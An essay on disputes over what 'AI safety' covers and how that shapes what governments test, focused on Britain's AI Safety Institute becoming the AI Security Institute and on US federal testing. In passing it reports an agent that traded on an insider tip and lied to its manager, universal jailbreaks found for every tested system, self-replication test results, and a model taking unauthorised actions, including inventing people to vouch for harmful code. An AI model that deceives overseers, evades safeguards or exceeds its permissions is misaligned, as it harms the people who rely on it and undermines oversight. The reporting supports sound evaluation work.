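# How the Definition of AI Safety Shapes What Gets Tested

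## How the word safety widened, and how a definition becomes a test

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence. Most people who work in it would accept that definition, but they disagree about which harms it covers. Some mean human extinction caused by a very capable system that escapes human control. Others also include hiring programs that mark down women, chatbots that leave lonely users worse off, and the loss of clerical jobs. Both usages appeared in the first days of November 2023. While the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced models, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech asking for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

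The dispute over the definition matters because governments, companies and outside auditors now test AI systems for safety, and a tester who has to choose what to look for will start with the harms that the governing document names. A wider definition might lead to more tests, spread the same testers over more harms, or change nothing but the wording. People on each side tend to assume one of these outcomes, but which one happens is an empirical question.

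### Safety before AI

Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and railway signals had a settled meaning for "safety" long before anyone applied the word to AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) keeps that meaning almost unchanged, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, takes the core of this definition from William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, uses nearly the same wording.

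Risk here combines likelihood and severity, in the simplest version by multiplying them. A fault that injures one user in 10,000 then carries the same risk as a fault that injures one user in 100 but does a hundredth of the damage to each. The word "unacceptable" is there because no complicated machine is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Habli insists that this is a social decision, and that it makes no sense without specifying to whom the risk is acceptable and given what alternatives. Harm means harm to human health, property or the environment. Under health, safety engineers have traditionally counted death, fractures, burns and severe psychological injury. They also study milder mental states, such as the overload of a pilot facing a crowded display, but mostly because an overloaded pilot may crash.

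The definition had force because it came with a way to set numerical limits on risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the numerical analysis of risk. They distinguish a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society is willing to bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accepted in ordinary life. Industrial standards turn such tolerances into pass marks for single components. Under safety integrity levels, for example, a protective system at the lowest level may fail at most one in ten times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most one in 10,000.

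Such figures can be estimated only for a known use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly. Habli observes that their developers often deliberately avoid stating a definite purpose, so nobody has a list of hazards to work through or a way to estimate how often each will occur. This problem is separate from the complaints about breadth, because it would remain even if the word safety had never widened.

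### Creep in two directions

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) use an idea from psychology to describe how the word safety widened. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam gave the name concept creep to the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. One of his examples was bullying, a term researchers in the 1970s used for repeated, deliberate attacks by children on weaker children. The term later took in single incidents, unintended ones, and victims as powerful as the bully. Haslam calls this spread to milder cases of the same thing vertical creep. The term also spread to new kinds of thing, including bullying among adults at work, shunning a colleague, and online abuse, which is called horizontal creep.

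Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' definition as their baseline and find that it has widened along both axes. Horizontally, they identify two additions. The first is systemic injustice, meaning harm that works through social structures and affects whole groups or institutions, such as biased lending or propaganda that undermines elections. A discussion paper for the 2023 summit listed bias and disruption of labour markets under "societal harms", and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government that year for a broad definition that would extend to poor labour conditions in the AI supply chain. The second is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently removes its control over its future. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped from trauma to effects on mood. Researchers now propose safety benchmarks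 (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that cover offensive language or a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing.

They attribute the widening mainly to the technology. Valves and signalling systems don't flatter people or converse with millions of them at once, so engineers had no reason to ask about harms of that sort. They acknowledge that politics also plays a part, since whoever sets the boundary of a field influences its funding and decides whose expertise counts.

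How much of this is creep depends on the baseline, which is open to dispute. A system that killed everyone would plainly harm human health, so classing extinction, one form of existential risk, as a new kind of harm seems odd at first. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why extinction itself would be a new kind of harm. The real difference between extinction and a reactor accident seems to be that there is no operating record from which to estimate the likelihood of extinction.

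Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace "AI safety" as the name of a field to worries, from the mid-2000s on, about hypothetical machines with general intelligence. Existential risk was therefore part of "AI safety" before algorithmic bias was, although it was a late addition to the engineers' word "safety". Each side of the dispute can thus argue that the other's concern was added later.

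Fearnley and Habli do not call the change progress or decline, and they list both good and bad effects. They expect more complete risk management, because people who consider many harms together notice how one contributes to another and where reducing one increases another. They also expect better safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting; British nuclear engineers developed the practice more than sixty years ago. When safety can mean many things, whoever writes the case has to state which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Both benefits are still largely prospective, since Fearnley and Habli support them with a growing literature of proposals for assessing harms rather than with completed assessments.

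The drawbacks they describe are easier to observe. The field has split into factions. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun", while other researchers keep their distance from the movements associated with existential risk. Blurred boundaries also make it harder to tell which benchmarks measure safety. At worst, they allow a developer to present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the word may no longer guide anyone's work.

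### How wide should the word be?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the fullest case for a broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. On their Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety exactly when it tries to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from building or using AI systems. They compare this with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so that work counts only if it uses that discipline's methods. They ask which concept it would be best to have, rather than how people use the term. On their view, a good concept should explain what unites existing AI safety research and should help to reduce harm.

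Their argument is persuasive on the first point. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. A definition that covers only the bomb instructions separates two problems with the same cause. The Engineering Conception has the opposite fault, since it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which nearly everyone regards as central to the field.

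On the second count they imagine rival research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent and consults experts on the same principle. Another first sets aside everything that is not catastrophic. The first, they argue, will prevent more harm. To the worry that work on catastrophe would then lose out, they reply that it would lose only its automatic priority: if it really prevents the most harm, it will still come top. (They add that they suspect it will not.)

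This is nearly true by definition, since a community that ranks projects solely by harm prevented ought to prevent more harm than one that ranks them in some other way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still need to show that adopting the broad definition leads a community to rank projects this way. A public institute with a fixed staff might instead, for example, give each item on a longer list of harms a token share of its time so that nobody can say it ignored one. Ranking also requires a common scale for comparing harms as different as a rigged loan decision and a small chance of a pandemic, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not supply.

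They limit the definition in a footnote, which says that safety work assumes the outcome in question is harmful and that someone with enough information could measure whether it has occurred. Research that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. So even the broadest definition available presupposes measurement and leaves out a good deal, including most questions about who may legitimately hold power over whom.

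*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper by researchers at York, would include psychological harm in AI safety but exclude systemic harm because it is hard to measure. Safety engineers identify a risk, analyse how likely and severe it is, and then evaluate whether it is acceptable. Each step is difficult for a slow loss of trust in elections, which takes years, depends on politics and economics as much as on any model, and can't be measured from a model's outputs. The paper cites earlier work that describes such risks as in some sense "non-testable".

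They think psychological harm is more tractable, because clinicians already have instruments for measuring distress and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a legal precedent by defining harm as physical or psychological. They count even frustration and sadness as harm, but this does not make every irritating chatbot unsafe, because whether the harm is acceptable is judged afterwards. To show that existing methods can handle such harm, they draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of risk analysis, with an abusive chatbot reply at the knot. The left side shows causes, such as developers monitoring the system too little, and barriers that might block those causes, such as more adversarial testing. The right side shows the consequences for the user and measures that soften them, such as a cap on how much one person can use the system.

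The draft's reason for drawing the line does not quite support where it draws it. Racial and gender bias is on its list of systemic harms, yet anyone with access to a hiring program's decisions can count how many men and how many women it accepts, though no such count is possible for propaganda's effect on democratic institutions. If testability is the criterion, some systemic harms meet it, and some psychological harms, such as gradual dependence on a chatbot over several years, may well not. The draft also describes safe AI systems as a subset of ethical ones, but by its own account a system can be perfectly safe and still be unjust. The subset relation does hold for harms, since every safety harm is also an ethical concern.

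The York position has shifted, which suggests the question is hard even for people who have spent years on it. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, an earlier version of the paper with the definition, Habli (2024) wanted the concept to be "both expansive and specific" and to cover harms from social bias to physical accidents. The 2025 version drops the phrase and leaves open whether discrimination belongs to safety or to responsible AI more generally. Fearnley and Habli, who both signed the draft against systemic harms, took no side in their paper on concept creep later that year.

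Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson begin with a different complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They noted that large AI companies professed to invest heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from products already on the market. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, they argue that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. They also call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Despite the dispute over values, this brings them closer to the older safety engineers, who have always held that safety belongs to a whole system in use. But the approach demands a lot of testers, because an evaluation, meaning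 a systematic test of what a model can do, tends to do or does to its users, is far easier to run in a laboratory than in a welfare office.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) argues against any such widening by comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He argues that no agency would have the capacity to do that and also prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He adds that the people who guard against bioweapons should probably not be the people who check whether an image generator shows enough ethnic diversity. Using one word for both jobs also carries a political risk, because a public row over diversity can damage the work against bioweapons. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has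 warned of extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti that the two projects need different names.

The comparison is a good one, but it is a stronger argument against a single agency than against a single word. In the United States a separate body enforces the law on discrimination at work, and several bodies could likewise each test for the AI harms they understand best, whatever the umbrella term. The objection is stronger when a government founds one institute and makes it responsible for everything the word covers. Albergotti thought this was happening with the new US AI Safety Institute, whose remit ran from nuclear weapons through privacy to workforce skills. Nelson rejected the premise in a reply printed with the article, arguing that safety work on algorithms had always been broad and that the British government had recently tried to narrow it to technical questions about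 future systems.

Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) gives one reason neither party is likely to win outright. Wang treats safety as a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different communities can work on together while each understands it in its own way. This vagueness helps build coalitions, but it also means that a model one community judges safe may not be safe by another's definition. Wang compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which stresses discrimination and independent audits, with SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet the standards of either one without meeting those of the other.

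These debates also concern the boundary between safety and security. Lin and colleagues propose to draw it by intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If transmission noise alters the message, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match, and Bob will notice. But an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum, and Bob will notice nothing. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The same channel passes a test for accidents but fails a test for attacks, so choosing which word applies in effect decides which test to run. Policy usage is looser, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety.

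### From a word to a test

All of these writers argue about the first step of a longer process, which is naming a harm. Somebody then has to assign the testing to a particular tester, such as the developer, a public body or an outside auditor. The tester turns the harm into something measurable, and somebody sets a pass mark and a consequence for missing it. A harm can drop out at any step, and one named in a document's preamble may not appear again in that document.

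Fearnley and colleagues describe a small study that measured a harm without defining what would count as a failure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether popular AI tools encourage eating disorders. It gave ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI a set of prompts with phrases such as "thinspiration", and found harmful material in 23% of cases. It also gave three image generators 20 prompts each, and 32% of the pictures they returned showed unhealthy bodies. Nobody had decided in advance what rate would be tolerable, for which users, or what a company above that rate must do, so the study could not establish whether 23% was a failure, though most readers will feel that it is. By contrast, even the lowest integrity level for a protective system in a chemical plant allows at most one failure in ten demands.

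Khlaaf and Myers West care most about the pass mark. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that developers keep the engineers' vocabulary but drop the thresholds that gave it content. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no number and no definition of catastrophe. They also ask who should choose the number. In Starr's view, technical experts in a democracy only estimate the risk, and elected bodies and regulators decide how much of it people should bear. A developer that sets the threshold for its own product takes on both roles. A definition of safety can lack a pass mark whether it covers only catastrophe or everything, so their complaint is separate from the dispute about breadth.

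Four questions will show how far any particular document gets, whether it is a law, a company's pledge, a technical standard or the report that accompanies a new model:

1. Which harms does the document name?
2. Which of them must somebody test for, who does the testing, and how?
3. Is there a pass mark?
4. What follows a failure?

The second question draws the most distinctions. "Must" separates a duty from an aspiration, and "who" matters because testers differ in what they can access. As Habli notes, a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model usually lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. Answers to the fourth question vary widely. A failure might block a release, trigger a fine, oblige the developer to publish the result, or have no consequence.

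### Dilution and strengthening

Evidence could contradict either of two claims about how a broader definition of safety affects testing. The dilution claim is that naming more harms leaves each one tested less, or less strictly. The strengthening claim is that naming a harm as a safety matter creates tests that would not otherwise exist.

A wider definition of safety can dilute testing by spreading the same hours over more harms. Suppose an institute has 1,000 hours of evaluators' time. It can spend 250 hours on each of four harms, but only 50 on each of 20. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At six trials an hour, 250 hours allow 1,500 trials, which would put the upper bound at 0.2% if none fail. Fifty hours allow 300 trials, for an upper bound of 1%. Testers might report "no failures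 found" in both cases, even though the second bound is five times as high. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000, the figure for the highest integrity level, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 5,000 hours on a single harm at this pace.

In real testing, software can run many trials unattended, so the scarce hours are those of the experts who design the tests and interpret the answers. The institute also doesn't have to divide those hours equally. It could give each of the 16 new harms ten hours and still leave 210 for each of the original four, which would lose little, but the tests of the new harms would be mostly for show. If a broader mandate brings in five times the money, or other testers with their own staff, all 20 harms can have 250 hours each, and the original four lose nothing. Politics could therefore affect the budget. Wang's idea of a boundary object suggests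 that a broad definition attracts allies, who might bring funds, while Albergotti expects it to attract enemies.

Evidence of dilution would be that, after a body widens its list of harms, the harms already on the list receive fewer hours, fewer or shallower tests, or a looser pass mark. One would also have to rule out other explanations, such as a general budget cut or a new government with other priorities. If testing for the older harms held steady or grew while the list lengthened, the claim fails in that case. The claim can also be checked when a body shortens its list. The remaining harms should then get more attention, and if they do not, breadth was probably never what limited their testing.

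To show strengthening, a test must have started after the harm was named, and there must be a traceable link between the two, such as a clause that obliges a developer to run the test. It is harder to show that the test "would not otherwise exist". A bias test that discrimination law already required doesn't count, because it didn't depend on the word safety. According to Fearnley and Habli, new kinds of AI produce both the new harms and the wider use of the word, so a test for emotional harm may exist because chatbots appeared, and might have been created whatever the harm was called. The most informative comparison would be between two similar harms, or two similar jurisdictions, where the safety label was used in only one case. The evidence against strengthening is simpler: a harm that a document named years ago and that nobody has tested for since.

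Both claims could be true. A wider definition could reduce testing for older harms and start testing for new ones in the same year, and the question would then be whether the gain outweighed the loss. Both could also be false if the people who decide what to test pay little attention to definitions.

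## The UK institute that changed its name from Safety to Security

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) started work in November 2023 with a remit that ranged from biased software to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. AISI publishes some of its testing, so outsiders can check whether the tests changed after the renaming.

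### A broad mandate and a narrower agenda

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that the government had built up over the previous four months. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that it would explore "all the risks", including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the details in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", DSIT listed four areas that early tests would probably cover:

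- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that would help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon;
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination;
- system safety and security, chiefly how well a model's safeguards withstand attack;
- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself.

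DSIT added that both safety and security were in scope.

These areas do not include jobs, although the government had raised the subject only weeks before. Its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI*, sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms included labour-market disruption, bias and a degraded information environment. The paper covered bias in some detail, noting for instance that deleting race and gender from training data rarely helps, because a model can infer both from names and locations. But the government stated that the paper was not its policy, so it did not require anyone to test for the risks it listed.

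The government's guide to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one individual to the whole world. It included psychological and economic harms. This definition is about as broad as the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, but the same guide limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international processes and domestic work on AI regulation. The government had thus begun handling bias elsewhere before AISI existed.

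*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has a similar structure. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it. They recognised that human rights, fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, among other issues, needed attention. They then turned to "particular safety risks" from frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, especially risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave the developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing, but set no pass mark and no consequence for developers that did not test.

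In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, a collection of reactions, John Tasioulas complained that the Declaration stretched safety to cover nearly every value. He is only half right about the text. The Declaration lists safety as one item alongside fairness and privacy, and it ties the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to the opportunities of AI rather than to its safety. Tasioulas also partly welcomed the stretching, because he hoped it amounted to an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. His Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt made nearly the opposite complaint in the same collection. He argued that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Tasioulas was describing the preamble and Mittelstadt the agenda, and what AISI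 went on to test was closer to the agenda.

### The new name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and it would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle also included loss of control, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

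The mention of free speech is odd, because none of DSIT's four areas had included it. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the change as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration, which renamed its own institute later that year. Both governments had just refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Meyer's interpretation is an inference about motive, but it would explain why a minister ruled out work on free speech that the institute had never been assigned.

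Officials insisted that little was changing. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the name matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that the focus had been on security from the start. A DSIT spokesperson made the strongest claim, saying in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

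Critics saw the change as a real loss. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and to the government's earlier commitment to tackle such harms through AISI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that a government which stops asking what data goes into AI models leaves the decision to the biggest internet platforms. AISI's plans for examining training data were never far advanced, though; in 2023 DSIT had mentioned analysing it for bias only as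 an example of a tool AISI might build.

### What AISI tested

AISI ran bias tests and described two of them in its first published results, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). In one, it repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues on a wider and newer range of image generators. It gave each model the same prompts and kept the first 12 pictures. The newer models produced better pictures but repeated the same stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some still produced mostly non-white faces.

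AISI designed the other test itself. It invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a language model play a friend recommending a career. It then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which is a neat way to isolate the effect of each. One invented teenager liked French and history. With affluent parents, this teenager was told to become a diplomat in 93% of cases and a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% for diplomat and 74% for historian. AISI chose careers because it wanted to test a bias that does concrete harm, in this case through a difference in earnings. It did not name the model or say how large a gap would be too large.

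These tests belonged to a set of demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, which AISI cautioned was not meant to present robust evaluations research. The other demonstrations dealt with misuse and loss of control. AISI put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. Apollo Research, an outside partner, built a simulated trading agent that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager.

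AISI was already moving away from bias at this point. It planned to follow the bias work with studies of "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It had chosen Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead its work on societal impacts. Its summary of that work covered how AI affects the people who talk to it and what they use it for, but did not mention bias.

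Three months later AISI (2024) published an evaluation of five language models already in public use. It tested whether they could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act on their own in ways that were hard to control, and whether their safeguards held. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), AISI identified the models only by colours. AISI reported nothing on bias or any other societal harm. In November 2024 AISI and the American institute carried out their first joint test of a model before its release, described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities.

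The main evaluations in AISI's dated list of publications run as follows:

| Published | Harm or ability tested | Method | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Bias by race, class and sex | Repeated image prompts; career advice for invented teenagers | Open and closed image models; a language model |
| February 2024 | Cyber and biological misuse; safeguards | Experts' scores, 101 biology questions, attempts to bypass safeguards | Language models from 2021 to 2023 |
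| February 2024 | Loss of control | Demonstrations by outside partners | AI agents built on language models |
| May 2024 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | Question sets, agent tasks, attacks on safeguards | 5, unnamed |
| November 2024 | Biology, cyber, software skills, safeguards | Joint UK–US test before release | 1 (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| December 2024 | Cyber, biology, software skills | Joint UK–US test before release | 1 (OpenAI's o1) |
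| *February 2025* | *AISI becomes the AI Security Institute* | | |
| September 2025 | Misinforming voters | Survey and randomised trials | Chatbots in public use |
| November 2025 | Acting against users' or developers' intentions | Alignment tests | 3 versions of Claude |
| December 2025 | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, persuasion, emotional dependence | Question sets, agent tasks, expert attacks, trials with people | More than 30 since 2023 |
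| Early 2026 | Multi-step cyberattacks | Two simulated computer networks | 7 |
| Early 2026 | Fraud and cybercrime | Three criminal scenarios | Text-based models |
| Spring 2026 | Cyber | Hacking challenges and simulated attacks | 2 (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5) |
| April and June 2026 | Flattering users; hiding that one is an AI | Varied phrasings; a benchmark in five languages | Language models and speech systems |
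| July 2026 | Cyber | Joint UK–US test | 1 (Kimi K3) |
| September 2026 | Unsanctioned attacks by AI agents | Simulations | GPT-6 Astra, against earlier OpenAI models |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of results from before and after the institute's renaming. In most tests, AISI ran each task ten times per model. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

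The institute also studies societal harms. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. In trials on political persuasion, larger models changed more minds, and methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. More reassuringly, people in a separate experiment who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who searched the web.

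Bias is absent from these results. AISI said it looks for societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves aside more diffuse economic and environmental effects. Bias fits that rule poorly, since AISI's own image study had found that stereotypes persisted as the pictures improved. The rule may therefore have excluded bias implicitly.

### Did any bias test stop?

AISI's published work doesn't show that the renaming ended any bias testing. The two bias tests appeared a year before the renaming, and no title or summary in AISI's list mentions another, before or after February 2025. AISI releases only some of its results, so there may have been unpublished work. Three months before the renaming, AISI still named "the impacts on society" as one of the targets of its evaluations. It had also invited grant applications on topics that included bias in transport and emergency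 services, as Meyer pointed out.

Kyle's weaker claim, that the published work did not centre on bias, is therefore correct. The spokesperson's claim that bias had never been a priority is wrong, because DSIT itself had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". Birtwistle was right that the government had dropped a commitment, though AISI had published very little under it. AISI's later work does not support Meyer's report that it was no longer keeping an eye on societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI running amok, since it went on to publish more on both. Its website has one post tagged "Human Influence" from before the renaming and four from after it.

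If testing for bias had diluted AISI's work on other harms, dropping it should have freed effort for them. Security testing did grow after February 2025, but the bias work had consisted of two small demonstrations, which can't have been holding security testing back, and models were improving so fast that AISI had more to test anyway. The renaming is therefore too weak a test to settle whether dilution occurred.

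The 2023 mandate named bias as a safety matter, but no new bias test can be traced to it. AISI published two bias tests, but it had already built them for the summit where the government launched the institute. Kyle named fraud in February 2025 and set up a team for criminal misuse, and about a year later AISI published a method for measuring how far models can help with fraud and cybercrime. Work on persuasion and emotional dependence, which had a team and a leader from early 2024, also led to published studies. In these few cases, having staff assigned to a risk seems to have mattered more than having the risk on the official list, and it made no difference whether the institute's name said safety or security.

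### Who took over bias

In his letter, Kyle gave his own department, DSIT, responsibility for addressing bias through two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". DSIT's work on AI assurance (checks that give people grounds to trust a system) is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. The spokesperson added that the government was also supporting regulators.

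Birtwistle had said it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address these harms. The letter described programmes, but Kyle did not assign anyone to test the most advanced models for bias. A scheme that pays for remedies is useful, but it does not measure whether a new model gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers. Albergotti's argument for dividing responsibilities among agencies would support moving work on bias out of AISI if the receiving body ran its own tests.

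### What AISI can require

AISI cannot require anything of developers. In 2023 DSIT said that AISI was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not aim to designate any system "safe". Its tests therefore have no pass mark, and there is no penalty for a bad result. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models because, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it has no legal power to make them share.

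Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had voluntarily given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to what they found. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, compares this cooperation with the company's refusal in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and the preceding model, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by inventing people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

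The White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's freedom to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise restricted to selected US organisations. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

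In November 2026, Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for firmer policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. The first was the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks", which is where the old safety engineers started, and the second was the lack of statutory powers for model access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had already tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That power would still be weaker than a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, which the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected in December. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas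 if it imposed such a law alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

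## US federal testing, from the 2023 executive order to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, was founded in November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and added "Super Intelligence" to its name in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, most of them voluntary. Presidential orders have affected its testing more than the name changes have.

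### What the 2023 order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Such an order directs federal agencies until a later president revokes it. Biden's order opens with a long list of harms, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and threats to national security. It then sets out eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and the others include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Because the order addresses bias and lost jobs mainly under these other principles, it treats safety fairly narrowly despite covering a broad range of AI issues.

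The testing duty for companies was narrower still, applying to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Reaching the higher figure would take about two months on 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

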